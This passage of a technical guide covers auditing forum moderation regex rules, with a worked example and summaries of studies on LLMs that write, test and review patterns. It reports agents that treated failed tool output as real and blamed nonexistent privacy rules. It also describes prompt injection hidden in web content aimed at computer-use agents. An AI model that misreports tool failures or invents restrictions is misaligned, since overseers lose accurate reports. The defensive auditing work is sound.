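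Another of the models' mistakes resembles the one about `100*`. A model described an expression equivalent to `a*[ab][ab]*a` as "ending with a", but the pattern requires at least two letters, so the string "a" fits the description without matching the pattern. In both cases the model overlooked one required character, and the shortest possible string exposed the error. Very short strings are therefore a good first check on a model's description of a pattern. Shelat and colleagues also noticed that models often tested their automata only on strings that should be accepted. Many of the human-written tests in Wang and Stolee's study had the same gap.

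Newer models have since replaced all the models in these tables, so the scores are a poor guide to current error rates. The scores also reflect what models could do by reasoning alone, whereas a coding agent can run the pattern in the real engine. Dong and colleagues found that ordinary programs solved in under a millisecond what took the models seconds or minutes. To check whether a pattern matches a particular string, the auditor should have the agent run it. The model's reasoning then matters mainly for choosing which strings to try.

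### Writing a pattern from examples

*Is Reuse All You Need?* compares three ways to get a pattern from examples of strings it should and shouldn't match: asking a language model, running a program that constructs patterns automatically, and searching a database of 334,716 existing patterns. The researchers asked each of nine models for a strict, a balanced and a loose version, and gave it up to three chances to correct mistakes. The best model was OpenAI's o3-mini, which newer models have long since overtaken, and the best automatic program was RFixer.

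| Method | Strings handled correctly, whole-text | Strings handled correctly, partial | Tasks with over 95% correct, whole-text | Tasks with over 95% correct, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 97.1% | 74.9% | 95.3% | 63.6% |
| Reusing a pattern | 98.1% | 65.1% | 89.6% | 4.6% |
| RFixer | 88.0% | 55.9% | 86.1% | 40.0% |

The partial-matching results matter more for blocklists, which usually search for a phrase anywhere in a message. In these tasks, the model has to work out which characters of a matching example belong to the pattern, whereas in whole-text tasks they all do. Someone who gives "get free nitro here" as an example might want to block the phrase "free nitro" or every mention of nitro. For a rule that only blocks, the model may do better than the 74.9% result suggests, because it doesn't matter which part of the message the pattern matches.

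A pattern can also fit its examples and still be far too broad. One task was to recognize loopback addresses, which a computer uses to contact itself and which begin with 127. RFixer's answer was:

`(([12\.570]){3}){3,5}`

This accepts "127.0.0.1", but also "555555555" and any other text of 9, 12 or 15 characters containing only full stops and the digits 0, 1, 2, 5 and 7.

The researchers therefore also compared the new patterns with the developers' originals on strings close to the boundary. A score of 1 means both patterns made the same decision on every string. o3-mini averaged 0.65 on whole-text tasks and 0.38 on partial ones. Some of these differences aren't mistakes by o3-mini, however. The developer's loopback pattern accepts the impossible address "127.999.0.1", while o3-mini's limits each number to 255.

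A separate score measures strictness, from −1 for the loosest patterns to 1 for the strictest. o3-mini averaged 0.07 on whole-text tasks and −0.58 on partial ones, so its patterns were looser on the kind of matching a blocklist would use. The printed formula for the score contradicts this description because it gives −1 to the strictest possible pattern. This is probably an error in the write-up, since RFixer averaged about −0.98 and its loopback pattern is very loose.

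Telling a model how the examples arose can help a lot. Gupta and colleagues gave GPT-5 sequences in which a hidden automaton had marked each letter as 0 or 1, and asked for the next mark. They compared it with a crude method that looks for the same last few symbols earlier in the sequence and copies what came next. GPT-5 was right 83.6% of the time and the crude method 93.5%. When they told GPT-5 that a machine with three states had produced the marks, and asked it to reason step by step, its accuracy rose to 96.7%. They tested GPT-5 on only 30 automata, but an auditor can easily apply the lesson by explaining what the rule is for and how the software uses it, instead of pasting in a list of caught and missed messages.

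### Repairing a pattern with counterexamples

Repair is a slightly different task because the model or program starts with an existing pattern. *Is Reuse All You Need?* cites earlier work by Tang and colleagues that added a repair step to model-written patterns. The repaired patterns handled between 71.2% and 86.4% of the given examples correctly. RFixer, a repair tool, scored 88.0% on whole-text tasks when it started with `.*`, which matches everything, but 32.9% when it started with a single example string. An audit usually starts with a pattern that is almost right, and neither setting tested that.

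Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, built a system that corrects a model repeatedly. After each attempt, a program compares the model's pattern with the correct one and returns strings on which they disagree. Suppose the correct pattern is `free +nitro`, with one or more spaces between the words:

1. The model proposes `free nitro`. The program returns "free", two spaces and "nitro", which the pattern should match but doesn't.
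2. The model proposes `free *nitro`. The program returns "freenitro", which the pattern shouldn't match but does.
3. The model proposes `free +nitro`, and the program finds no more differences.

The program can also combine many counterexamples into one pattern, such as `S[0-9]#run`, which stands for ten strings that expose the same mistake. Before each new attempt, the model has to explain what went wrong with the last one.

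Liu and colleagues found that models sometimes propose a pattern that contradicts examples they have already seen. An inner loop therefore checks every proposal and asks the model to try again if the pattern is invalid or mislabels a string. If no attempt passes, the system keeps the one with the best score:

score = ½ × (1 if the pattern is valid, otherwise 0) + ½ × (1 − errors ÷ examples)

A valid pattern that mislabels 2 of 20 examples scores 0.95.

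On the hardest problems in two collections, the full system had success rates of 38.1% and 74.1%, compared with 3.2% and 38.9% for ordinary prompting. These gains reflect the whole system, including the explanations and extra attempts, so they don't measure the effect of counterexamples alone. The system still failed on most of the hardest problems in the first collection.

The automaton study by Shelat and colleagues had similar results. When a model failed on a hard problem, they first showed it counterexamples, which fixed 31% of the failures for GPT-5.1, 53% for Grok and 32% for Gemini. They then described the error, and finally revealed exactly where it was. Even after all these hints, between 39% and 54% of these failures remained.

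In both studies, the researchers could generate counterexamples from the right answer, which an auditor doesn't have. Liu and colleagues point out that feedback can also come from test cases or known facts about the intended pattern. A moderator could save posts that the rule must catch and posts that it must leave alone, and run every proposed repair on them. The model would then have to fix the errors that these posts expose, but it could still introduce others. Comparing the old and new patterns as automata would reveal any changes in what the rule matches, and the moderator could decide which ones to accept.

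### Reviewing rules against their stated purpose

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, October 2026) gives the most direct evidence about review. Its system is designed to protect agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. An attacker can hide instructions in a forum post or an email, and an agent that reads them may obey. The system covers the whole content area by default, and an allowlist of rules uncovers the parts that only the site's operator can write, such as a navigation menu. Language models, not people, wrote these rules.

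The model that proposed and reviewed the rules was GPT-5.6-Luna, which is no longer part of OpenAI's newest generation. It worked in four steps:

1. It described the site in general terms, including where visitors can add content.
2. It proposed rules from an outline of the page in which only the length of each text was visible. A malicious page therefore couldn't influence the proposal. Every rule included a note such as "top navigation bar: renders Home/Questions/Tags/Users".
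3. It learned how many elements each rule covered and revised the list.
4. It read the page's real text and checked each rule against its note. It also checked whether the site's operator had written everything the rule would uncover. It could delete rules at this stage but not add any.

Seip and colleagues measured the effect of the last step on 160 screens, where people had labeled 12,229 elements as trusted and 8,515 as untrusted.

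| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Rules per screen | 11.8 | 10.6 |
| Untrusted free text left visible | 6 | 0 |
| All untrusted elements left visible | 212 | 117 |
| Trusted elements wrongly hidden | 6,683 (54.6%) | 7,561 (61.8%) |

The review hid 95 of the 212 previously visible untrusted elements (45%) and 878 of the 5,546 previously visible trusted ones (16%). About nine in ten of the elements it hid were harmless. Seip and colleagues accept this because a hidden button only makes the agent less useful, while a visible instruction from an attacker could make it do harm. The 117 untrusted elements that remained visible were values such as dates, prices and counts, which can't contain an instruction.

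The 16% doesn't measure how often the model wrongly flags a rule. A rule that uncovers fifty menu items and one visitor's comment is faulty, so the model is right to delete it, even though this also hides the fifty harmless menu items. The published figures don't show how many of the deleted rules were faulty.

The fall from 6 to 0 is also weak evidence because it rests on only six cases. A reviewer that misses 39% of such elements would still catch all six about 5% of the time. If several of the six came from the same rule, the evidence is weaker still.

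There are two reasons to expect worse results on a typical forum's rules. First, every rule in the study came with a statement of its purpose. Long AutoModerator files often lack these, and a model that has to guess a rule's purpose from its pattern may describe a bug as intended. Second, GPT-5.6-Luna was reviewing its own proposals with information it didn't have when it wrote them. Some of the improvement may come from seeing the text for the first time, and a moderator who wrote a rule after reading hundreds of posts has already had that advantage.

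The study also shows that reusing a review can be risky. When the researchers applied one page's rules to other pages of the same type, no untrusted free text became visible. When they applied the same rules to a different type of page on the same site, 4.8% of the untrusted free text became visible because the notes no longer fitted the pages.

Models also leave gaps when they write blocklists. Seip and colleagues compared their allowlist for web pages with an earlier blocklist method, in which the model lists what to hide. With GPT-5.6-Luna writing the rules, the blocklist left 36.7% of the untrusted free text visible and wrongly hid 4.7% of the trusted elements. The allowlist left no untrusted free text visible but wrongly hid 56.3% of the trusted elements. The two methods also differ in other ways, including how they process the page, so the type of list may not explain the whole gap.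 But incomplete lists written by people tend to err in the same directions, with blocklists showing too much and allowlists hiding too much.

### Using a model on a moderator's rules

None of these experiments tested a model on a blocklist written by moderators and counted the bugs it found. They support using a model to suggest errors, but an auditor can't use them to estimate how many errors the model missed.

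False alarms could also take up much of the auditor's time. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 10 of a forum's 200 rules are faulty, and that a model flags 80% of the faulty rules and 10% of the sound ones. It would flag 8 faulty rules and 19 sound ones, so only about 30% of the flagged rules would be faulty.

The auditor can reduce this number by requiring a witness string with every objection. If the objection is that `\bscam\b` catches "scamper", running the pattern on that string shows that it doesn't, and the auditor can discard the objection. If the objection is that the pattern misses "scams", running it confirms the claim. The moderator then only has to decide whether the rule should catch "scams", which is much easier than judging a regex.

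A model could also help with that decision, but its answers need checking, because even the strongest models in Yang's test misjudged some agent actions. The auditor can give the model the rule's purpose and a sample of posts the rule caught or let through, then compare its answers on a random part of the sample with a moderator's. This measures the model's error rate on the forum's own posts, which no published score can provide.

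## When does a language model hide the errors?

A language model can make a bug harder to find, most directly when someone asks it to write tests for an existing rule. Each test needs a correct answer, and a model given only the rule records whatever the rule does as correct. The tests then describe the matched set instead of checking it against the intended set.

Take a short Python filter whose author wanted to catch "free nitro" in any capitalization but forgot the case flag:

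```
def is_blocked(message):
    return bool(re.search(r"free nitro", message))
```

A model that sees only this function might write these tests:

```
assert is_blocked("get free nitro here")
assert not is_blocked("hello everyone")
assert not is_blocked("FREE NITRO")  # case-sensitive
```

All three tests pass, but the last one checks for the function's actual behavior, which is the opposite of what the function's author wanted. If somebody later adds the case flag, this test will fail, and whoever sees the failure may think the fix broke something and undo it.

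*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) calls a test "fault-enforcing" if it passes on the faulty code and fails on the corrected code.

### How often do generated tests protect a bug?

Charoosaei and colleagues took 145 pull requests from three large Python projects: SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They produced 60,780 altered versions of the code by making small mechanical changes, as in mutation testing. They threw out every version that the project's own tests caught, since a developer would have noticed those faults before merging.

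They also kept only faults that some test could expose. To check this, they showed a model the correct and faulty versions together and gave it up to eight attempts to write a test that distinguished them.

For each remaining fault, Claude Haiku 4.5 received the code before the pull request, the faulty code after it, and the differences between them. It wrote a test for the changed lines and could revise it for up to six turns. The researchers then ran the test on both the faulty and the correct version.

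| Kind of test | On faulty code | On correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy example, the injected fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error. The generated test passed only if the call raised that error.

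Part of the gap between enforcing and revealing tests comes from the procedure. The model had to revise each test until it passed on the faulty code, and a test that passes there can't reveal the fault. The table includes revealing tests only because the researchers kept tests that still failed after six turns. Ordinary test generators discard such tests. Of the tests that passed, 21% enforced a fault for SciPy, 11% for Qiskit and 29% for pandas.

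A model given the correct code alongside the faulty code wrote a test that exposed every one of these faults. When it saw only the faulty code, it had no way to tell which behavior was right.

The researchers then followed 2,480 pairs of a fault and a test that enforced it through the projects' later pull requests. By the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced the fault. Nearly all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code, and only seven began to expose the fault. This is not very surprising, because nobody in the simulation was reviewing the tests or looking for the faults, but it does show that ordinary development rarely exposes such a test by accident.

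When the researchers combined faults from many pull requests in one codebase, generated tests still enforced 83% to 92% of them, while the developers' tests detected only 14% to 30%. The detection range is a lower bound, because some tests failed only when all the faults were present, and the researchers couldn't tell which fault was responsible. Counting those cases would raise the range to 34% to 57%. The results also depend on how the faults were selected, since the experiment began with faults that the developers' tests had already missed.

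It is uncertain how far these results carry over to safety rules. The faults were artificial and in library code, nobody checked the tests before accepting them, and Haiku 4.5 is a small model. The percentages also apply only to faulty code.

A model may do better on a blocklist, because the words often reveal the rule's purpose. It may guess that the rule is meant to catch "FREE NITRO". But in a rule that matches WHO, the health organization, case-sensitivity is intentional, and nothing in the pattern distinguishes the two situations.

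An earlier experiment found the same tendency. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, gave four models correct or faulty code from 24 Java projects, together with a correct or wrong expected result, and asked whether the result was right. The models tended to judge by what the code did rather than what its developers intended, and in some settings they were right less than half the time. They did up to 15% better at writing expected results when the tests had meaningful names. A rule name like `nitro_offers_any_case` therefore probably gives a model more useful information than `rule_17`.

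### Hide the rule from whoever writes the answers

The obvious remedy is to write down what the rule is for and have the model write tests from that, without seeing the rule. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much this helps. They collected faulty programs that five language models had written for short Python tasks and had the models write tests under different conditions.

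The tests caught about 14% of the faults when the faulty program was already in the conversation, and 25% when the model started a new conversation with only the task description.

When the models saw both the description and the code, their tests caught 13.2 percentage points fewer faults than tests written from the description alone, and only 1.9 points more than tests written from the code alone. The models mostly ignored the description when they had the code.

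Asking the model to reason step by step, or to check its own tests, still left a gap of 13.4 points. Writing more tests didn't close it either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it had to check its work and 4,374 when it worked from the description alone, but the smaller set caught more faults.

Even vague descriptions helped. When the researchers removed detail from the descriptions in one of the three task collections, the resulting tests still beat those generated from the full descriptions and code by 10.6 to 14 points. A moderator's description can be as simple as "block offers of free Nitro, however people spell it" and still be useful.

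At a detection rate of 25%, the tests missed three faults in four. The researchers had picked faults that were hard to expose, and the models had written both the faulty programs and the tests from the same descriptions, so a model that misread a task when writing the program could misread it again when writing the tests. A model's tests might catch more faults in a moderator's rule, because the model didn't write the rule, but the study didn't measure this.

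Tests written from the description often exercised the faulty behavior less than the other tests did, yet they detected more faults, probably because their expected answers were better. An auditor could therefore use the pattern to choose test strings, with the near-miss methods described earlier, and hide the pattern only from the person or model who decides what should happen to each string. Konstantinou and colleagues didn't test this combination.

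A language model sometimes can't find a bug without a written description of what the code should do. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a model reviewed short Python functions with one planted bug each. The functions initially came with descriptions of the correct behavior. After the researchers replaced these with neutral descriptions, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function. Where the model always found the bug, the code still contained clues to it.

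Four models from three companies scored in the same range, so checking with another company's model may not help. Each experiment had only five functions, so the percentages are very rough. The low scores are still plausible, because a model is no more likely than a solver to notice that a $1,000 refund limit should have been $100.

### Explanations that sound right

People also ask models to explain rules. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (Chen et al., 2025) cites research on programmers who check generated code only by asking the model about it. For `\bscam\b`, a model might reply that the rule catches any message about scams. That explanation is easy to read and nearly true, but it hides the fact that the rule misses the word "scams".

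In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026), people judged 1,756 explanations from three automated program repair systems and found 69.3% of them wrong. The best system used GPT-4o, and 57.1% of its explanations were wrong. The other two used a much smaller model from 2023. Current models probably do better. One of the wrong explanations came with a repair that was also wrong but passed every available test, so the explanation and the repair each made the other look correct.

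The researchers built a detector that looks for contradictions. It makes altered copies of the faulty program, some with the same bug and some with a different one, and asks the model how to fix each copy. Then it asks whether each explanation also applies to the original program. The answer should be yes for copies with the same bug and no for the others. If most of the answers are wrong, the detector flags the original explanation.

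Depending on the repair system, 88% to 96% of the flagged explanations were wrong, and the detector found 50% to 72% of all the wrong ones. The first figure would be lower if wrong explanations were rarer. For the GPT-4o system, it would fall from 88% to about 38% if only one in ten were wrong.

A person reading the explanation isn't a reliable safeguard. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 programmers short Python functions, each with a model-written assertion (a condition the function's result should always meet). The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

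One function returned the elements that two lists have in common, without duplicates. Only 10% of the programmers who saw the wrong assertion for it noticed the error. A single example is enough to reveal it, since for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1].

In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud as they worked. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion to be wrong, they worked through an example that broke it, but in 14 of those 18 they did so to confirm a suspicion they already had. Somebody who finds an explanation convincing has no such suspicion, so the demand for witness strings should cover favorable claims as well as objections. Each claim needs a string that would disprove it if it were false, and somebody has to run that string.

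Some errors are hard to spot by reading the code, which is why running it matters. One case in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) depended on the Python expression `1 in (True, False)`, which is true because Python treats 1 as equal to `True`. A small model that saw only the code change accepted it in all five votes. When the researchers added a list of general warnings, the model rejected the change all five times. But with warnings of this kind it also rejected 75.5% of acceptable changes, so the rejections are weak evidence that it had found the error.

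The auditor should also look at the test output, not just ask the model to run tests. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that reviewers from the Claude 5.5 family accepted at least 45% of wrong patches even though they could run code. For over half of those patches, however, it was debatable whether the task required the behavior that the patches got wrong.

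### Comments and labels that sway a reviewer

A reviewer usually sees a rule together with a comment, the author's name and perhaps a commit message (the note a programmer attaches to a change). These can change the reviewer's verdict even when the rule is the same.

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, added comments to correct and incorrect programs and asked six models to judge them. When the words "correct code" appeared at the top of the Python programs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 35% of the incorrect ones, up from 19%, and 83% of the correct ones, up from 64%. The comment made the model more lenient but no better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones.

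Comments that misdescribed the task made models more likely to reject correct programs. GPT-4o recognized 86.5% of correct Java programs without such comments and 59.8% with them. Having the models write test cases before giving a verdict didn't remove these effects.

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, found similar shifts when eight more recent models looked for security flaws. They varied who had supposedly written the code, how the prompt described the task, and what an earlier automated check had supposedly concluded. The wording of the task had the largest effect on average.

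An earlier verdict could also change how many flaws a model found. When the prompt said that a check had marked the code "SAFE" instead of "VULNERABLE", Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate for flaws in C and C++ code fell by 28 percentage points, and its false alarm rate fell by 32 points. GPT 5.2's detection rate rose by 9 points, so an auditor can't correct for the bias by assuming it has the same direction in every model.

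*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites an experiment in which separating the code from comments that nobody could verify worked better than the simplest approach, telling the model to distrust them. It also cites a contrary result, in which misleading comments had no significant effect on the most capable models, but that test had only 100 samples and could have missed a moderate effect.

Incomplete comments can mislead people too. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers were less accurate with comments that left out part of what an assertion required than with exact comments. They were also more confident with the incomplete comments than with no comment.

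Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers each review the same four pieces of code under different labels. The engineers rated the code higher when its author was labeled as senior, but a commit message saying the author had used AI made no detectable difference. They left about as many comments either way, so the seniority label changed their opinion of the code but may not have changed how many bugs they found.

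A comment is often the only record of what a rule is for, so removing every comment would remove the intention that the reviewer needs. A workable compromise is to keep statements of purpose and delete claims about success. The reviewer can check a rule against "Should catch offers of free Nitro in any capitalization", but "Catches all Nitro scams, tested in March" may lead the reviewer to assume that somebody has already checked it. The author's name and any earlier verdict can also be deleted.

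### Invented restrictions

An agent that audits a live system depends on tools, such as a search of the moderation log, and these can fail without an error message. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) tested how agents report such failures. Four models handled routine office requests with simulated tools that reported success but returned an empty list, a blank value, an unexplained code or a mostly empty record.

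In 56.6% of the 396 usable runs, the agent treated the broken result as real information. This figure probably overstates dishonesty, because Singh counted a reply that no profile data was available as a fabrication, and a working database also returns an empty list when there is no such record. The problem for an audit is the same either way, because an agent that searches a broken log and reports "no violations" has in effect passed the rule.

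In some runs, the agent blamed a restriction that didn't exist. This rose from 1 of 396 runs to 15 of 380 (3.95%) when Singh added a standard instruction to protect privacy and not share restricted information. For example, an agent that was asked for a patient's allergies blamed "privacy and security protocols" when the tool had returned nothing.

Some of these replies may have been sincere attempts to follow the new instruction. Every run had a broken tool, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents would have refused to share the same records if the tools had worked. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, were also old by 2026.

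Still, this mistake could easily mislead someone testing a safety rule. Suppose an auditor asks an agent to run a forbidden command, and the agent replies that security policy doesn't allow it. The auditor may record that the deny rule works, even though the command failed because the network connection was lost.

Singh proposes a program that raises an alarm when a tool returns nothing and the agent's reply contains a phrase such as "not authorized" or "privacy". It raised no false alarms in the 396 original runs, but its word list, which is also hand-written, was too narrow to catch the only invented restriction among them. In that run, the agent said the task exceeded "the limitations of the functions" it had.

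A more reliable approach is to read the software's own record of what the tool returned and which rule applied. Before trusting a search that returns nothing, the auditor can also search for something known to be there, such as a planted violation from the same day.

### Leave the disagreements to a person

With the rule's results in one column and answers from someone who hasn't seen the rule in another, a person needs to look mainly at the rows that differ. For the Nitro filter, the comparison might look like this:

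| Message | What the filter does | Answer from the stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| get free nitro here | Blocks | Block |
| FREE NITRO | Allows | Block |
| Nitro isn't free | Allows | Allow |
| "free nitro" links are scams, don't click | Blocks | Allow |

The second row shows the missing case flag. The last row is a policy question, since some moderators would accept losing a few warnings to keep the rule simple. Neither decision requires the moderator to read a regex. Nguyen Tung and colleagues used a similar procedure to label their explanations. Two people judged each explanation separately, and a third joined only if they disagreed or one was unsure.

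With this method, no one sees an error that both columns share. If the stated purpose doesn't cover other spellings, the filter and the model may both let "fr33 nitro" through. The moderator should therefore also read a random sample of the rows that agree. If 60 such rows contain no mistakes, the 3/*n* rule for clean samples gives 95% confidence that at most about 5% of the agreed answers are wrong.

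## How would an audit of one small rule set go?

Here is an invented filter for a busy general-interest forum. The posts and counts in this example are invented too.

```
1  allow  post contains  forum\.example/rules
2  block  link host      ^spam\.example|ads\.example$
3  block  post contains  (free|cheap|) pills
4  block  post contains  \d{3}-\d{3}-d{4}
5  block  post contains  \b(idiot|moron)\b
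```

The software searches for each pattern anywhere in the post, except for rule 2. For that rule, it converts the host names of links to lowercase and searches only those. Matching for the other rules is case-sensitive. The first matching rule determines the outcome, and a post that matches no rule is allowed.

### Write down what each rule is for

The auditor first asks the moderators to state each rule's purpose in one sentence and to give two examples the rule must match and two it must not.

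| Rule | Purpose | Must match | Must not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, exemption | Let moderators quote blocked words when they link to the forum's rules | Moderator: "Don't say moron, see forum.example/rules"; moderator: "We remove ads for cheap pills: forum.example/rules" | Member: "Read forum.example/rules, moron"; member: "Get cheap pills, forum.example/rules" |
| 2, links | Block links to spam.example and ads.example, including subdomains | spam.example; ads.example | spam.example.org; myads.example |
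| 3, pills | Block offers of free or cheap pills | "free pills here"; "cheap pills, no prescription" | "Do vitamin pills work?"; "My dog spits out pills" |
| 4, phone numbers | Block phone numbers written like 212-555-0142 | "Call 212-555-0142"; "Text 646-555-0117" | "Meet on 2026-11-05"; "Part no. 9212-555-01427" |
| 5, insults | Block the insults "idiot" and "moron" | "you idiot"; "what a moron" | "an idiotic plan"; "That's an oxymoron" |

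The auditor then works roughly from the cheapest method to the most expensive, and leaves the live rules alone until the repairs are ready.

### Run a pattern checker

A pattern checker doesn't need any posts and takes minutes. Most checkers read program code, not a forum's settings, so the auditor copies the five patterns into a short script.

SonarSource's check for anchors flags the link rule. The `^` applies only to spam.example and the `$` only to ads.example, so the rule also wrongly catches spam.example.org and myads.example. SonarSource suggests, as one repair, grouping the alternatives: `^(?:spam\.example|ads\.example)$`. (The `?:` only keeps the engine from saving the group's text.) This pattern no longer catches those two sites, but it also misses www.ads.example, which the faulty pattern caught. The moderators want to block subdomains, so the better repair is `(^|\.)(spam|ads)\.example$`.

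The pill rule has an empty alternative after the last bar. That makes "free" and "cheap" optional, so the rule catches any post in which "pills" follows a space, including the one about vitamin pills. Whether a checker notices depends on which one the auditor uses:

- SonarSource has a check for empty alternatives, but it ignores one at the beginning or end of a group, because some authors use it to make the group optional.
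- JetBrains' *Empty branch in alternation* describes a check with nearly the same exception.
- The Perl check in MetaCPAN's *Perl::Critic::Policy::RegularExpressions::ProhibitEmptyAlternatives* reports the fault by default. It also has an option to permit an empty alternative if more text must follow the group, and " pills" does follow it here, so with that option on the check would probably miss the fault.

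The first two checkers would also accept `(|spam|scam)`, the kind of group that locked people out of the South Azerbaijani Wikipedia. GitHub's check for patterns that always match would flag that group but not the pill rule, which still requires " pills".

An auditor with a tool for comparing patterns can also find the fault by deleting one alternative at a time. The pill rule matches exactly the same posts without `free|`, and a word that makes no difference to a rule is almost certainly a mistake.

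None of these checks applies to the other three rules. In particular, `d{4}` is a perfectly good way to ask for four d's.

### Compare the rules with each other

Rules 2 to 5 all block, so it doesn't matter which of them catches a post. The exemption comes first, has a different action, and overlaps with all four. A comparison program would report four correlations, with a witness such as "cheap pills forum.example/rules".

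The purpose listed in the table shows that the moderators didn't want this, which the program can't determine on its own. They wanted to exempt their own reminders, but the rule exempts anyone who pastes the link. A better pattern wouldn't fix this, because a member can post exactly the same text as a moderator.

Moving the exemption to the end wouldn't help either, because the filter would then block the moderators' reminders. The software already allows posts that match no rule, so an allow rule in last place never changes a decision. The exemption must also require that the post comes from a moderator's account.

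The comparison finds no dead rules. Even the phone rule passes, because it matches "123-456-dddd" and no earlier rule covers that text. The program cannot determine whether anyone would write such text.

### Run the test strings

The auditor now runs the 20 examples from the table through the complete filter. The filter gets eight wrong, two for each of the first four rules. Both phone numbers get through, which exposes the missing backslash.

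The auditor should test the complete filter here. The pill rule alone correctly catches "Get cheap pills, forum.example/rules", so testing only that rule would miss the fault in the exemption.

The insult rule gets all four of its examples right, because the moderators thought of the same simple cases as whoever wrote the rule. To find other cases, the auditor gives a language model the five purposes without the patterns, for the reasons in the previous section, and asks for twenty more examples per rule. For insults, the output might include "Idiot!", "you idiots" and "MORONS". The moderators confirm that they want to block all three, but the rule doesn't catch any of them.

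The model's examples are useful even if some are silly, since a moderator can discard those in seconds. But the auditor still has to check the model's description of a pattern by running the pattern, since the model could easily describe the phone rule wrongly as blocking American phone numbers.

Repaired rules need to be tested too. The obvious repair to the phone rule is to add the backslash, which gives `\d{3}-\d{3}-\d{4}`. This catches both phone numbers, but it also flags "Part no. 9212-555-01427", which contains 212-555-0142. The broken rule handled the part number correctly only because it matched almost nothing. Adding `\b` at both ends of the repaired rule prevents this false match.

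The auditor's draft now looks like this:

```
1  allow  moderator's post contains  forum\.example/rules
2  block  link host                  (^|\.)(spam|ads)\.example$
3  block  post contains              (free|cheap) pills
4  block  post contains              \b\d{3}-\d{3}-\d{4}\b
5  block  post contains              (?i)\b(idiot|moron)s?\b
```

It gets all 20 original examples right. One of the model's suggestions still fails, because the pill rule catches "Are these gluten-free pills?" The moderators decide to accept that error.

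### Check the hit counts and plant violations

The moderation log shows how many posts each of the old rules decided last month.

| Rule | Posts |
|---|---|
| 1, exemption | 1,900 |
| 2, links | 1,400 |
| 3, pills | 4,300 |
| 4, phone numbers | 0 |
| 5, insults | 5,200 |

On a forum where people post phone numbers every day, a month without a match means the phone rule is broken. The other totals are harder to interpret. Moderators wrote only 240 of the 1,900 posts that matched the exemption, but the total alone looks harmless. The pill rule's 4,300 matches could mean a wave of spam or a rule that catches too much. The insult rule's total can't include the insults it missed, so that rule appears to work best.

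The counts for later rules are also slightly too low. The first matching rule decides the outcome, so a post with both cheap pills and an insult counts only for the pill rule.

Some software doesn't name the rule in its log, which makes such counts hard to get. On Reddit, moderators can get around this by giving each AutoModerator rule a reason that appears in the log, as *ModSandbox* explains.

Planted violations add little at this stage. The auditor uses an ordinary member's account to post one example for each block rule that the rule must catch. The filter blocks "you idiot" as it should, and only the phone number gets through, a failure the auditor already knew about.

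The test strings become more useful once the repairs are live. Suppose the forum keeps its rules in a JSON file, and someone pastes in the new insult rule without doubling the backslashes. Each `\b` turns into a backspace without raising an error, so the rule stops catching anything. The test strings passed before the paste, so only a test on the live system would reveal this.

### Replay past posts

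Before installing the draft, the auditor runs the old and new rules on the last 100,000 posts, including those the old rules blocked. The moderators then read only the posts that the two versions treat differently.

| Rule | Change | Posts | What the moderators find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, exemption | Newly blocked | 12 | Insults and ads from members who had included the link |
| 2, links | Released | 35 | Harmless links, mostly to roads.example |
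| 2, links | Newly blocked | 8 | Links to www.spam.example |
| 3, pills | Released | 210 | 185 harmless posts and 25 ads |
| 4, phone numbers | Newly blocked | 60 | 57 ads and private numbers, 3 mentions of a crisis helpline |
| 5, insults | Newly blocked | 140 | 131 insults, 9 posts about Dostoevsky's novel *The Idiot* |

Three of these results require another change. The 25 ads contain "Free pills" with a capital F or "cheap diet pills". The old rule caught them only because it caught nearly every mention of pills. The auditor changes the pattern to `(?i)(free|cheap) (diet )?pills`.

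Nobody had thought about helplines, because the phone rule had never blocked a phone number. The exception for the helpline belongs inside the phone pattern. If the helpline's number is 800-555-0199, the pattern becomes `\b(?!800-555-0199)\d{3}-\d{3}-\d{4}\b`, which still catches a post that contains the helpline's number and another number. An allow rule for the helpline just above the phone rule would repeat the fault in the exemption, because anyone could get their own number past the filter by adding the helpline's number to their post.

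How to handle the posts about Dostoevsky is a policy decision. The old rule didn't block posts for containing the novel's title because it ignored capitalized words. The moderators decide that rule 5 should hold posts for review instead of blocking them.

The auditor adds the surprising posts to the test strings. The *ModSandbox* tool supports this with two collections, one for posts that a rule should catch and one for posts that it should leave alone. It shows what share of each collection the current rule catches.

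Some forums can't easily do a replay. Reddit's AutoModerator, for example, applies a changed rule only to new posts. Social Media Today reports that Reddit is expanding a test of Rules Hub, a tool that will let moderators preview a rule before they turn it on and review logs of how it performs.

A replay of two versions can't reveal what both of them miss, such as "free pi11s".

### Read a random sample of allowed posts

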